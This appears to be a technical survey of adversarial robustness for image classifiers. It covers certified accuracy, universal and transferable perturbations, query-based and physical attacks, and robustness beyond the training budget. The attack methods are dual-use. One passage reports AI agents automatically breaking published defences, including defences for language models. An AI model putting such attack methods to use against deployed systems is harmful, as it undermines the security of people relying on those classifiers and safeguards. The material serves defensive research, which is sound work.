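At 8/255, the lower and upper bounds on these networks' true robust accuracy are within half a point of each other. That accuracy is less than half of the 73.71% that the best adversarially trained network keeps under attack at the same budget. Looseness in the proof explains at most 0.4 points of the difference. The rest arises because making the networks easy to certify lowers their accuracy.

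### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table lists the strongest recent results for ℓ2 budgets, with those of Carlini and colleagues for comparison. The radii 0.14 and 0.42 are rounded from 36/255 and 108/255.

| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Source | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | Hu and colleagues | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | Carlini and colleagues | 91.2% | 79.3% |
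| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | Hu and colleagues | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | Carlini and colleagues | 91.2% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing* | 75.2% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | Hu and colleagues | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | Carlini and colleagues | 82.8% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing* | 79% | 74% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | Hu and colleagues | 41.0% | 22.4% |
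| ImageNet | 1.0 | *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing* | 79% | 64% |

The 74% on ImageNet may not be a real improvement on 71.1%. It comes from only 100 test images, which gives a margin of error of almost 9 points, whereas Carlini and colleagues used 1,000. The 2025 results for CIFAR-10 come from 500 images.

Smoothing is much more accurate than bounded-sensitivity networks. On CIFAR-10, it certifies more images at a radius of 0.5 than the network of Hu and colleagues does at 0.42, and on ImageNet it leads by about 40 percentage points at a radius of 1.0. But the bounded-sensitivity network needs only one model call per certificate, while smoothing needs at least 10,000, so the network may be the only practical choice where every input needs a certificate in real time. However, its two ImageNet results come from separately trained models, so a user has to choose a radius before training.

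Certified and attacked accuracy are closer under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a leading adversarially trained network keeps 84.97% accuracy under attack. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports certified accuracy of over 70% at that budget, using a diffusion model itself as the classifier. Better proofs or better attacks could narrow the gap of up to 15 points. ImageNet has no such comparison because its leaderboard uses ℓ∞.

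### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

An ℓ2 certificate implies only a small ℓ∞ certificate. If an attacker can move each of d input values by ε, the whole change can have an ℓ2 length of ε√d. An ℓ2 radius R therefore guarantees robustness only up to

$$\epsilon_\infty = \frac{R}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

The divisor is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers an ℓ∞ budget of 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.33/255, a third of one brightness step, on ImageNet. Covering the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1. Brightening a whole ImageNet photograph by one step, which nobody would notice, is a change of ℓ2 length 1.5, so a certificate with a radius of 1.0 does not cover it.

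The conversion is also poor on small images. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and the variable-noise classifier of Sun and colleagues certified only 8.83% at 1.75. Interval bounds, which work with ℓ∞ directly, certify 35.3%. Larger images can tolerate more noise before their content disappears, as Cohen and colleagues point out, so σ could in principle grow with resolution and offset part of the loss. But the ImageNet results above use a σ of at most 1.0.

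A team should therefore choose the norm first and then a certification method that suits it. A certificate for either norm still does not cover changes larger than its radius, such as a large crop or rotation. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure.

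## How attacks scale across inputs, models and computing power

Robust accuracy and certificates describe a single attempt on a single input. Many attackers can try again on another input, reuse a perturbation that worked, or attack several models at once. How far an attack scales depends on how much effort one perturbation takes, how many inputs it works on, whether it works on other models, and how quickly success grows with effort. Adversarial training helps a lot with some of these factors but hardly at all with others.

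### Attackers who can choose their inputs

Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter may not mind which of ten pictures gets through. If each picture is robust with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k pictures is vulnerable is

$$1 - r^k .$$

| Robust accuracy | 1 input | 10 inputs | 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73.7% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
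| 90% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The first row is for the best CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard. To keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once with ten inputs below 5%, a network would need a robust accuracy of about 99.5%. The vulnerable inputs include the 6.3% of clean images that the leading network misclassifies without any attack. An attack succeeds on 21% of the images that the network classifies correctly, so an attacker with ten of these images has a 91% chance of succeeding at least once.

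Real inputs are often related, which breaks the independence assumption. Ten frames from one video show the same object in nearly the same pose, so they tend to be robust or vulnerable together. If they always were, trying all ten would leave the attacker's chance at 26%, the same as trying one. Robustness can also vary by class. Suppose a network has 90% robust accuracy on half of its classes and 57.4% on the other half, which still averages 73.7%. Ten images from one randomly chosen class give the attacker an 82% chance, but ten from a class known to be weak give 99.6%. An attacker who needs one particular input to fail, such as a photo of a specific person, can't choose among inputs and has only the single-input chance.

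An attacker who has the model's weights can test every candidate attack in private and submit only one that works, but an attacker without them sends the failed attempts to the defender, who may notice.

Attackers can also coordinate changes across inputs. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) study an attacker whose changes are measured by the total squared distance that all the inputs move. If two altered inputs are each closer to the other's original, swapping them produces the same pair with less total movement. Attacks that treat each input separately can miss these reductions, but this matters only to an attacker who cares about the whole set of altered inputs rather than any one of them.

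### What one perturbation costs

An attacker who has a model's weights needs very little computation to make a perturbation. At the speed of the ImageNet classifier that Cohen and colleagues timed, 20 steps of PGD would take less than a tenth of a second per image.

Extra computation soon stops helping an attacker against an adversarially trained network. In Croce and Hein's tests of the Mądry network, running all of AutoAttack instead of only Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss took many times as much computation but lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point more. A larger perturbation budget helps the attacker far more. When Amini and colleagues doubled the budget from 8/255 to 16/255, the small network they tested lost about three-quarters of the accuracy it had left at 8/255.

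An attacker without the model's weights has to rely on repeated queries. If the model returns confidence scores, this can work nearly as well as a white-box attack. With a limit of 5,000 queries per image, Square Attack reduced the Mądry network's accuracy by about four-fifths as much as the full ensemble did.

An attack takes many queries when the model returns only a label and the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that such attacks usually need 5,000 to 50,000 queries. In the paper's own test on an undefended ResNet-50, a method that searches by flipping the signs of a few entries of the perturbation needed 10,522 queries on average. Starting the search from a perturbation computed on a different, public model cut this to 2,350. If a service allowed 1,000 queries a day, the attack would take three days instead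 of eleven.

### One perturbation for many inputs

A universal perturbation is a single perturbation that causes errors on many inputs. The attacker computes it once and then only has to add it to each new input.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built the first universal perturbations for ImageNet classifiers in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. Their algorithm tests the current perturbation on each image in a set. If the label does not change, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would change it, adds it to the perturbation, and projects the total back into the budget. All the networks tested were undefended. With 10,000 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255, the resulting perturbation changed the labels of 78% to 94% of new images, depending on the network. With only 500 images, fewer than one per class, it still changed over 30% of labels on one network. A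 perturbation computed on the VGG-19 network also changed between 54% and 74% of labels on five other networks.

The linear cat-and-truck classifier helps explain why this is possible. The best attack on it depends only on the weights, which are the same for every image, so one pattern lowers every score by 0.96 and makes the classifier label every cat that scored below 0.96 as a truck. The same pattern pushes trucks further from the boundary, so with equal numbers of each it can cause new errors on at most half of the images. In a deep network the gradient varies from image to image, and how well a universal perturbation works depends on how similar the gradients are. With 1,000 classes instead of two, there are also more possible wrong answers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that most perturbed images ended up in a few dominant classes, which they suspect occupy large regions of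 image space.

Attacks have since become more effective with less data. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) compares several methods on AlexNet, an early convolutional network. With 500 images, the original method changed 49% of labels, and a later one called SGA changed 95%. On four networks not used to compute the perturbation, the two methods averaged 20% and 42%.

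An attacker who reuses one perturbation across many images needs a larger one. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) notes that a budget of 2/255 is often enough to do serious damage on ImageNet when each image gets its own perturbation, while universal attacks typically use 10/255.

### Why adversarial training works better against universal perturbations

Any defence against separate perturbations also covers universal ones of the same size. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, prove this by comparing the highest average loss that each kind of attacker can cause:

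$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

On the left, the attacker chooses one perturbation for all inputs, while on the right, the attacker can choose a new one for each input. The right side cannot be smaller, because the attacker could still choose the same perturbation every time.

In practice the gap between the two sides is wide, because different images pull a shared perturbation in different directions. Shafahi and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 under universal perturbations of 8/255:

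| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Adversarial, single-step attack | 91.42% | 51.0% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 87.25% | 86.1% |
| Universal perturbation, updated during training | 93.50% | 91.8% |

The PGD-trained network lost about one point of accuracy to a single fixed pattern. Mądry and colleagues' network, which had nearly the same clean accuracy, lost more than 40 points when each image got its own perturbation of the same size. Robust accuracy therefore greatly overstates the damage an attacker can do with one fixed pattern.

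The last row of the table shows a defence that needs less computation, for cases where universal perturbations are the only concern. Training keeps a single perturbation, improves it by one step on each batch, and uses it to update the weights, which takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. The same group later developed this into "free" adversarial training. The choice of attack during training matters. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned a network on ten precomputed universal perturbations, a newly computed one still changed 76% of its labels, compared with 94% before fine-tuning. The inequality holds in only one direction, so a network that resists universal perturbations may have no robustness to perturbations computed separately for each input.

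Mummadi and colleagues take a middle course and share each perturbation among a small group of images within a batch. To do the same damage as on an undefended network, a universal perturbation had to be about three times as large on a 200-class part of ImageNet, and five times as large on a task that labels every pixel of a street scene. The networks lost no more than 5% in accuracy, and the perturbations that still worked were plainly visible.

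### Perturbations that transfer to unseen models

An attacker can craft a transferable perturbation on one model (the source, or surrogate) and use it to attack another (the target) without querying the target. The usual difficulty is finding a source similar enough to the target, ideally one trained on the same data.

Xu and colleagues showed that one public model can be enough to attack many target models. They used CLIP, which matches images with text, along with the names of the target's classes and a set of unrelated public images. With these they computed a universal perturbation that moves CLIP's representation of any image towards the name of one chosen class and away from the others. This took 5,000 steps on batches of 64 images, about as much computation as attacking 16,000 images separately with 20 steps of PGD. The attacker does this computation once for each chosen class.

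The perturbation made 27 undefended CIFAR-10 networks give the chosen wrong answer on an average of 97% of images at a budget of 32/255 and 71% at 16/255. On ImageNet, the rates were 67% and 30%. The perturbations also worked on commercial image-search services. Xu and colleagues submitted 100 images with a "hen" perturbation of 16/255 to four of these services, and between 53% and 84% of the results were hens, related birds or objects with hen-like features. This is a generous definition of success, but the best earlier attack reached at most 23% on any of the four.

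Adversarial training made this attack much less effective. Thirteen CIFAR-10 models that used it, most of them trained for a budget of 8/255, gave the chosen answer on only 15% to 30% of perturbed images and classified 56% to 64% correctly. On ImageNet, eight robust models gave the chosen answer on 6% to 12%. This is good evidence of some protection well beyond the training budget, although only against perturbations from a source that had no adversarial training.

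### Robust models as sources of attacks

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested how well attacks transfer when the source model is robust. They adversarially trained 36 ImageNet architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, and compared them with standard pretrained versions. The main transfer test used four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each in a standard and a robust version. With each source, they perturbed 2,000 images within a budget of 16/255, using an attack designed to transfer between architectures, then measured the targets' accuracy on those images.

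Each row of the table averages 32 pairs of models. The last column compares accuracy under attack with the targets' average clean accuracy, which was 64.3% for the robust versions and 78.3% for the standard ones.

| Source | Target | Accuracy under attack | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | 13.16% | 80% |
| Robust | Standard | 26.58% | 66% |
| Standard | Robust | 48.09% | 25% |
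| Standard | Standard | 32.88% | 58% |

Attacks made using robust models worked better than those made using standard models, against both robust and standard targets. An attacker who could choose the source model would reduce a robust target to 13% accuracy and a standard target to 27%, so adversarial training made the target more vulnerable at this budget.

The perturbation budget explains much of that result. Awad and colleagues trained their robust models at 2/255 but tested them at 16/255. Direct PGD attacks at 5/255 already cut the models' accuracy to about 3% to 13%, so there was little reason to expect them to withstand 16/255. Transfer could not have done this much damage within the training budget. At 2/255, the eight robust targets kept an average of 36% accuracy under direct PGD, and a transferred attack of that size cannot do more damage than the best white-box attack, which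 could use the same perturbations. The study therefore does not undermine robustness claims that stay within the training budget.

All the sources had the same budget, so it cannot explain the difference between them. Awad and colleagues attribute that difference to shared features. Adversarial training makes networks rely less on faint textures, which differ from one network to the next, and more on parts of objects, which most networks use, so a perturbation that disrupts those parts works on many models. In one example, a robust network relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while its standard counterpart relied on feather texture and patches of background.

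A few attribution maps are weak evidence for a general mechanism, but the results for individual pairs mostly fit it. Attacks still transferred better between similar architectures. Those generated on a small robust vision transformer reduced a larger robust one to 6.9% accuracy and the robust convolutional targets to between 15% and 28%. A standard source could work better than a robust one when the target was a standard model of the same family. Attacks from the standard DenseNet-121 reduced the standard DenseNet-201 to 8.45% accuracy, compared with 11.95% for attacks from the robust DenseNet-121. All the robust models in the study were trained with "free" adversarial training and the same small training budget, so it remains unclear whether networks trained with PGD at 4/255 or 8/255 make equally good sources.

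Anyone can download a published robust model and use it to attack others. A team that fine-tunes a public robust network therefore leaves attackers with access to a model closely related to its own, even if it keeps the final weights secret. It should test the finished model with perturbations from public robust networks as well as standard ones, including at budgets above the one used in training. Testing only with standard networks would have put the accuracy of Awad and colleagues' robust targets at 48% instead of 13%.

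### Automating the design of attacks

Running an existing attack takes few resources, but designing an adaptive attack for an unfamiliar defence takes expert time. Nasr and colleagues observe that the best way to attack most image defences was for a person to write code for each one. Because this takes so much work, some weak defences have seemed safe for a time.

AI agents are beginning to take over the work. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, built a benchmark from 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified versions written as teaching exercises. An agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return perturbed versions within the usual budget. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy. In that preprint, from March 2025, the best single model broke 11 of the 51 published implementations,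 or about 21%. A few months later, the conference version by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported these scores:

| Agent | Published defences broken | Exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Several agents combined | 37% | 87% |

The earlier version also recorded where its best agent failed. Of the 51 defences, the agent ran 31 in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, and produced a working single-step attack on 13 and a working iterated attack on 11. Most failures therefore came before the attack itself, in getting untidy research code to run and making it differentiable. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of a software library. Because these are ordinary programming obstacles and the models tested were released by mid-2025, the scores probably understate what current agents can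 do. The cost was already low, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence for the models in the preprint.

The highest possible score on this benchmark may be well below 100%, because some defences are partly robust. The Mądry network would narrowly survive, since its accuracy under AutoAttack is just over half its clean accuracy. An agent could therefore fail either because it lacked skill or because no sufficiently strong attack exists.

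Agents have also made progress against defences for language models. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports that coding assistants raised attack success against three recent defences by up to 50–60%. In *Claudini*, agents with access to more than 30 earlier attack methods developed new algorithms that outperformed those methods. These agents improved the general methods, while those in AutoAdvExBench mostly adapted standard attacks to particular defences.

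Cheap attacks by automated agents matter most for defences that seem strong because nobody has made the effort to attack them. They should matter less for adversarially trained image classifiers, where standard attacks already come close to the best known results. Defenders can run the same agents on their own systems before release, for far less than it costs to train a robust model.

### Attacks in the physical world

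An attacker who works with physical objects cannot set pixel values directly. The perturbation has to survive printing, changes in distance, angle and light, and the camera's processing. Attackers can handle this by averaging the gradient over many simulated conditions, which is also how they defeat randomised defences. Simulating twenty views per step makes the computation take about twenty times as long, but the attacker has to do it only once for each object.

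Digital experiments suggest how much this preparation matters. Xu and colleagues computed their universal perturbation under small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and covered patches. Without these transformations, its success rate on four types of ImageNet network fell from 63–85% to 0.4–12%. The target images had not gone through a printer or a camera, so the transformations were helping the perturbation transfer to other models. A physical attack on an unknown model needs a perturbation that can both transfer and survive printing and photography.

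The larger obstacles to a physical attack are materials, access and time. Someone has to make the object and put it in place, often without seeing how the model responds, and each failure takes longer to correct than a failed query. Computing a separate perturbation for every frame that a camera will record is also impractical, but a universal perturbation avoids that problem. Mummadi and colleagues describe earlier work in which an attacker could stick a semi-transparent film on a camera to add the same pattern to every image. They also cite work that found universal perturbations that hid nearby pedestrians from a model that labels street scenes, which could in principle deceive an emergency braking system. Both results concerned undefended models, and applying the film requires access to the camera.

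Physical attackers can also exceed the usual limits on perturbation size, because a sticker can be as conspicuous as its surroundings allow. Adversarial training makes faint patterns less useful, but it cannot ensure that people notice stronger ones. When Xu and colleagues showed perturbed images to ten volunteers with expertise in adversarial robustness, most perturbations of 32/255 were visible, but the volunteers marked only 33% of those images as abnormal.

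## How far robustness extends beyond the training conditions

Adversarial training prepares a network for one set of changes to one collection of images. Once deployed, the network may face larger changes, changes of another kind, or images unlike its training data. Its robustness carries over to some of these conditions much better than to others.

### Larger budgets

Robust accuracy falls steadily as the perturbation budget grows, with no sudden drop at the training budget. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* gives AutoAttack results for a large ConvNeXt trained at 4/255. Its accuracy is 75.9% on clean images, 66.9% at 2/255, 56.1% at 4/255, 43.8% at 6/255 and 30.4% at 8/255. Each extra 2/255 lowers accuracy slightly more than the last. At 8/255, twice the training budget, the network still has over half of the robust accuracy it has at 4/255.

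Another 25 epochs of adversarial training at 8/255 raised accuracy against perturbations of that size to 33.2% and lowered clean accuracy to 71.7%. The model had therefore already gained most of its robustness at 8/255 from training at 4/255.

Networks that do well at one perturbation budget also tend to do well at others. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 706 models, for example by raising the ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 from 8/255 to 12/255. A straight line fitted from accuracy at the training budget to accuracy at the larger one explained more than 70% of the variation between models (R² above 0.7).

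### One network for a range of budgets

Training for a large budget lowers clean accuracy, so a team that mostly expects weak attacks might want several networks, each trained for a different budget. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, try to replace them with one network that takes the expected budget ε as an extra input. A small added network turns ε into a scale Γ(ε) and a shift B(ε) for each channel of the internal features F(x):

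$$\big(1+\Gamma(\epsilon)\big)\odot F(x) + B(\epsilon).$$

Training perturbs images using budgets drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, with extra weight on zero. The additions increase a ResNet-18's parameter count by 4.6% and its computation by less than 0.1%.

Hou and Liu report that this conditional network matches or beats the best specialist at every budget. On CIFAR-10 this is roughly true under 20-step PGD, but their AutoAttack results contradict it. The table shows those results for a WideResNet-28-10, along with averages calculated from them.

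| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 only | 94.67% | 85.66% | 73.62% | 44.23% | 7.42% | 61.1% |
| 2/255 only | 93.22% | 85.56% | 77.53% | 57.17% | 19.96% | 66.7% |
| 4/255 only | 90.91% | 84.95% | 79.14% | 63.09% | 31.49% | 69.9% |
| 8/255 only | 86.40% | 80.94% | 75.03% | 60.88% | 37.51% | 68.2% |
| Conditional network | 94.56% | 86.36% | 76.03% | 52.76% | 24.47% | 66.8% |

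An ordinary network trained at 4/255 has a better average than the conditional network and doesn't need the attacker's budget as an input. On the smaller ResNet-18, the conditional network leads by about a point. Some of the conditional network's robustness also appears to come from gradient masking. At 8/255, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered the conditional WideResNet's accuracy by 22 points and the specialist's by less than 8.

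The specialist models were also weak baselines. Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 scores 31.29% under AutoAttack at that budget. Li and colleagues list a score of 49.4% for a PGD-trained ResNet-18 with similar clean accuracy, using a faster test that gives results similar to AutoAttack's. Robust overfitting during 200 epochs of training or a weight decay far below the usual value may explain the difference.

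A more basic problem is that the network needs to be given the attack budget, which defenders do not know in advance. With the budget input fixed at 8/255, the conditional ResNet-18 has 87.4% clean accuracy instead of 93.9%. With the input at zero, its accuracy under PGD at 8/255 is only 11.7%. Hou and Liu leave unknown budgets to future work. They also tested budgets absent from training, but only between 3/255 and 7/255, within the range used in training.

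### Two norms on the same image

Changing the norm changes the shape of the allowed set as well as its size. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 each allow some perturbations that the other excludes. If all 3,072 values change by the ℓ∞ limit, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. If the attacker changes only one value, the ℓ2 budget lets it move by 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit.

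The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbation sets overlap. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows 254 values to change by the full 8/255, or all 3,072 to change by about 2.3/255. Training a network under one norm therefore also trains it against some of the perturbations allowed under the other.

Which budget is more dangerous depends on how many inputs the classifier relies on. Suppose a linear classifier gives k inputs a weight of size w and ignores the rest. The largest shifts in its score are

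$$\tfrac{8}{255}\,k\,w \ \text{ under } \ell_\infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5\,\sqrt{k}\,w \ \text{ under } \ell_2 .$$

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attackers can move the score equally far when the classifier uses k = 254 inputs. If it uses all 3,072, the ℓ∞ attacker can move the score 3.5 times as far as the ℓ2 attacker. If it uses only 10, the ℓ2 attacker can move it five times as far as the ℓ∞ attacker. Adversarial training under ℓ∞ tends to remove the weights on faint inputs, so the classifier uses fewer inputs and concentrated changes become relatively more dangerous.

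In deep networks, architecture strongly affects how well robustness carries over between norms. The table shows results from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* for four of its own 2023 networks and a ResNet-50 from earlier work, all trained only for ℓ∞ robustness at 4/255. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, so an ℓ1 limit favours attacks on a few values even more than an ℓ2 limit does. A convolutional stem is a short stack of convolutions that replaces a network's first layer.

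| Network | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 33.18% | 18.88% | 3.82% |
| Small ConvNeXt | 48.60% | 38.02% | 14.88% |
| Small ConvNeXt, convolutional stem | 49.46% | 48.42% | 24.52% |
| Large ConvNeXt, convolutional stem | 56.28% | 49.40% | 23.60% |
| Large vision transformer, convolutional stem | 54.66% | 56.30% | 32.06% |

The new first layer raised the small ConvNeXt's accuracy by less than a point under ℓ∞ but by about 10 points under each of the other norms. The paper leaves this difference unexplained. The large transformer is slightly less accurate than the large ConvNeXt under ℓ∞ but much more accurate under ℓ2 and ℓ1, so ranking the models by ℓ∞ accuracy alone would have hidden its main advantage.

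### A proved conflict between kinds of change

Robustness to one kind of change can rule out robustness to another. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proved this for the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, which has one strong feature and many weak ones. In the earlier numerical example, the strong feature is ±1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each of the 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03 times the label.

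An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can reverse the means of all the weak features but cannot flip the strong one. With an ℓ1 budget of 2, the attacker can flip the strong feature but can move the average of the weak ones by only 0.0002. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the ℓ∞ attack but not the ℓ1 attack, while the reverse is true of one that relies on the weak features.

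No classifier can resist both the ℓ∞ attack and the ℓ1 attack. The ℓ∞ attack on inputs of class +1 leaves their strong feature at +1 in 95% of cases and shifts the mean of their weak features to −0.03. An ℓ1 attack that always flips the strong feature of inputs of class −1 makes it +1 in 95% of cases and leaves the mean of their weak features at −0.03. The two groups then have the same distribution, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The average error over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

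Tramèr and Boneh proved a nearly identical result for ℓ∞ changes and small rotations and shifts. They placed the features on a grid, where a shift of up to three pixels can move the strong feature to any of 49 positions and hide it among the weak ones. A classifier can resist these shifts by ignoring those positions, but then it depends on features that an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse.

The theorems show that such conflicts are possible, but not that they occur in real images. To measure the conflict on CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained WideResNets each on one kind of change: ℓ∞ perturbations with a budget of 4/255, ℓ1 perturbations with a budget of 7.8, or rotations of up to 30° combined with shifts of up to three pixels. They trained other networks on two kinds together. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images when the attacker can choose the more damaging kind for each image.

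| Training | ℓ∞ or ℓ1 | ℓ∞ or rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| Only the other kind | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both kinds | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Best possible without a conflict | 66.2% | 71.0% |

The last row gives the weaker specialist's accuracy on its own kind of attack. A single network could match that accuracy if training against the two kinds did not conflict, but training on both falls about 5 points short. The conflict therefore seems much milder on real images than in the constructed task.

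### Colour, rotation and patches

ℓ∞ training gives almost no protection against rotation. From the averages that Tramèr and Boneh report, their ℓ∞-trained network classified about 9% of images correctly under the worst rotation and shift, compared with 5.9% for the undefended network. The network trained on rotations and shifts reached about 83% but had no ℓ∞ robustness at all.

Li and colleagues tested four other attacks without an ordinary norm limit. ReColor changes an image's colours, StAdv slightly displaces its pixels, and PPGD and LPA limit the change by a learned measure of how different two images look. ℓ∞ robustness on CIFAR-10 predicted robustness to ReColor well but was almost uncorrelated with robustness to StAdv and LPA. Progress on the standard leaderboard is therefore little or no evidence of progress against those two attacks.

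Hypersphere embedding, a training method, ranked 70th under the standard ℓ∞ test but third once the benchmark included shifted data and unfamiliar attacks. It scored 46.2% against the unfamiliar attacks, while the top network on the standard test scored 35.8%. The advantage may be real, but Li and colleagues ran the attacks with standard settings, so the method should be tested against an adaptive attack before a team relies on it.

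Patches far exceed both standard budgets. A square of 5 × 5 pixels covers only 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, but an attacker who controls it can change 75 values by up to 1 each, giving a perturbation with an ℓ∞ size of 1 and an ℓ2 length of up to 8.7. Robustness at 8/255 does not guarantee robustness to such a change. Training on visible masks may also protect mainly against masks similar to those used in training, since the networks fine-tuned on geometric masks performed much better on new shapes than on new colours.

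### Training on several kinds at once

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to train on several kinds of change. In the "max" strategy, the trainer runs every attack on each image and trains on the perturbation with the highest loss. In the "avg" strategy, the trainer averages the losses from all the perturbations. In the table above, the results for training on both kinds of change are for "max", which did up to 2 points better than "avg". Both strategies need a separate attack for each kind of change, so the computation required grows in proportion to the number of kinds.

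An attacker can also combine different kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh combined a partial rotation and shift with an ℓ∞ perturbation, scaling each down so that the two shared one budget. Accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Combining ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 3 points, as expected from their proof that combining norm-limited changes gives no advantage against a linear model. A threat model that lists several kinds of change should therefore specify whether the attacker may combine them.

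Training on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 together failed on MNIST for a different reason. Most pixels in an MNIST digit are black, and the network learned to ignore any brightness below a threshold. That blocks ℓ∞ attacks, but an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a single pixel past the threshold. The gradient is zero below the threshold, so PGD could not find these perturbations during training and the network never learned to resist them. It looked robust until gradient-free attacks cut its accuracy to about 50%. Even strong adversarial training can therefore produce gradient masking when the training attack suits only one of the norms.

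Later measurements on CIFAR-10 also showed a small gain on unfamiliar attacks and a larger loss at the standard setting. Li and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained with the "avg" strategy on ℓ∞, ℓ2, ReColor and StAdv attacks. It averaged 30.5% over the six attacks that the benchmark treats as unfamiliar, against 27.9% for a ResNet-18 trained only with PGD. But at the standard 8/255 it scored 39.9%, against 49.4% for the ResNet-18. The gain also overstates how well the ResNet-50 handles unfamiliar attacks, because its training had included three of the six (ℓ2, ReColor and StAdv).

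Training on the learned measure of visual difference worked better against unfamiliar attacks. With an added penalty on how much a perturbation changes the network's features, it reached an average accuracy of 47.8% against them, but only 29.4% against ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. That trade-off may suit a team that expects colour changes and distortions, but not one that expects ordinary ℓ∞ attacks.

### New data

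*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that new data can mean new objects or familiar objects in a different setting. Li and colleagues kept the classes the same but changed the images. For each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used four alternative test sets and 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and compression, each at five levels of severity. They then attacked these images with the perturbation budget used in training, so the networks were tested on unfamiliar images and adversarial perturbations together.

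Average robust accuracy fell by 18 points for ℓ∞ models on CIFAR-10 and by 27 points on ImageNet. Some conditions caused much larger drops on CIFAR-10, such as fog (30 points) and changes in contrast (32 points). The table shows CIFAR-10 results for three ℓ∞ networks.

| Network | Clean, familiar data | Clean, new data | Robust, familiar data | Robust, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16 | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
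| TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 | 84.9% | 66.5% | 52.6% | 31.6% |
| Wong and colleagues, fast training | 83.3% | 64.9% | 43.3% | 25.3% |

The most robust of the three networks keeps 63% of its robust accuracy on new data, compared with 58% for the least robust, which came from fast training. Between these two networks, each extra point of robust accuracy on familiar data comes with about 0.7 points on new data, which is a substantial gain. Li and colleagues describe diminishing returns because the most robust network loses 26 points and the least robust only 18, but the most robust network also starts from a higher accuracy.

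For most of the shifts, a straight-line fit predicting networks' robust accuracy on new data from their robust accuracy on familiar data explained over 90% of the variation. The standard test is therefore a good guide for choosing between networks, but its score is not the accuracy to expect in use. The line fits less well for noise, fog and contrast, and some networks fall far from it. One training method, HAT, lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. A team should therefore test its chosen network on images from its own setting.

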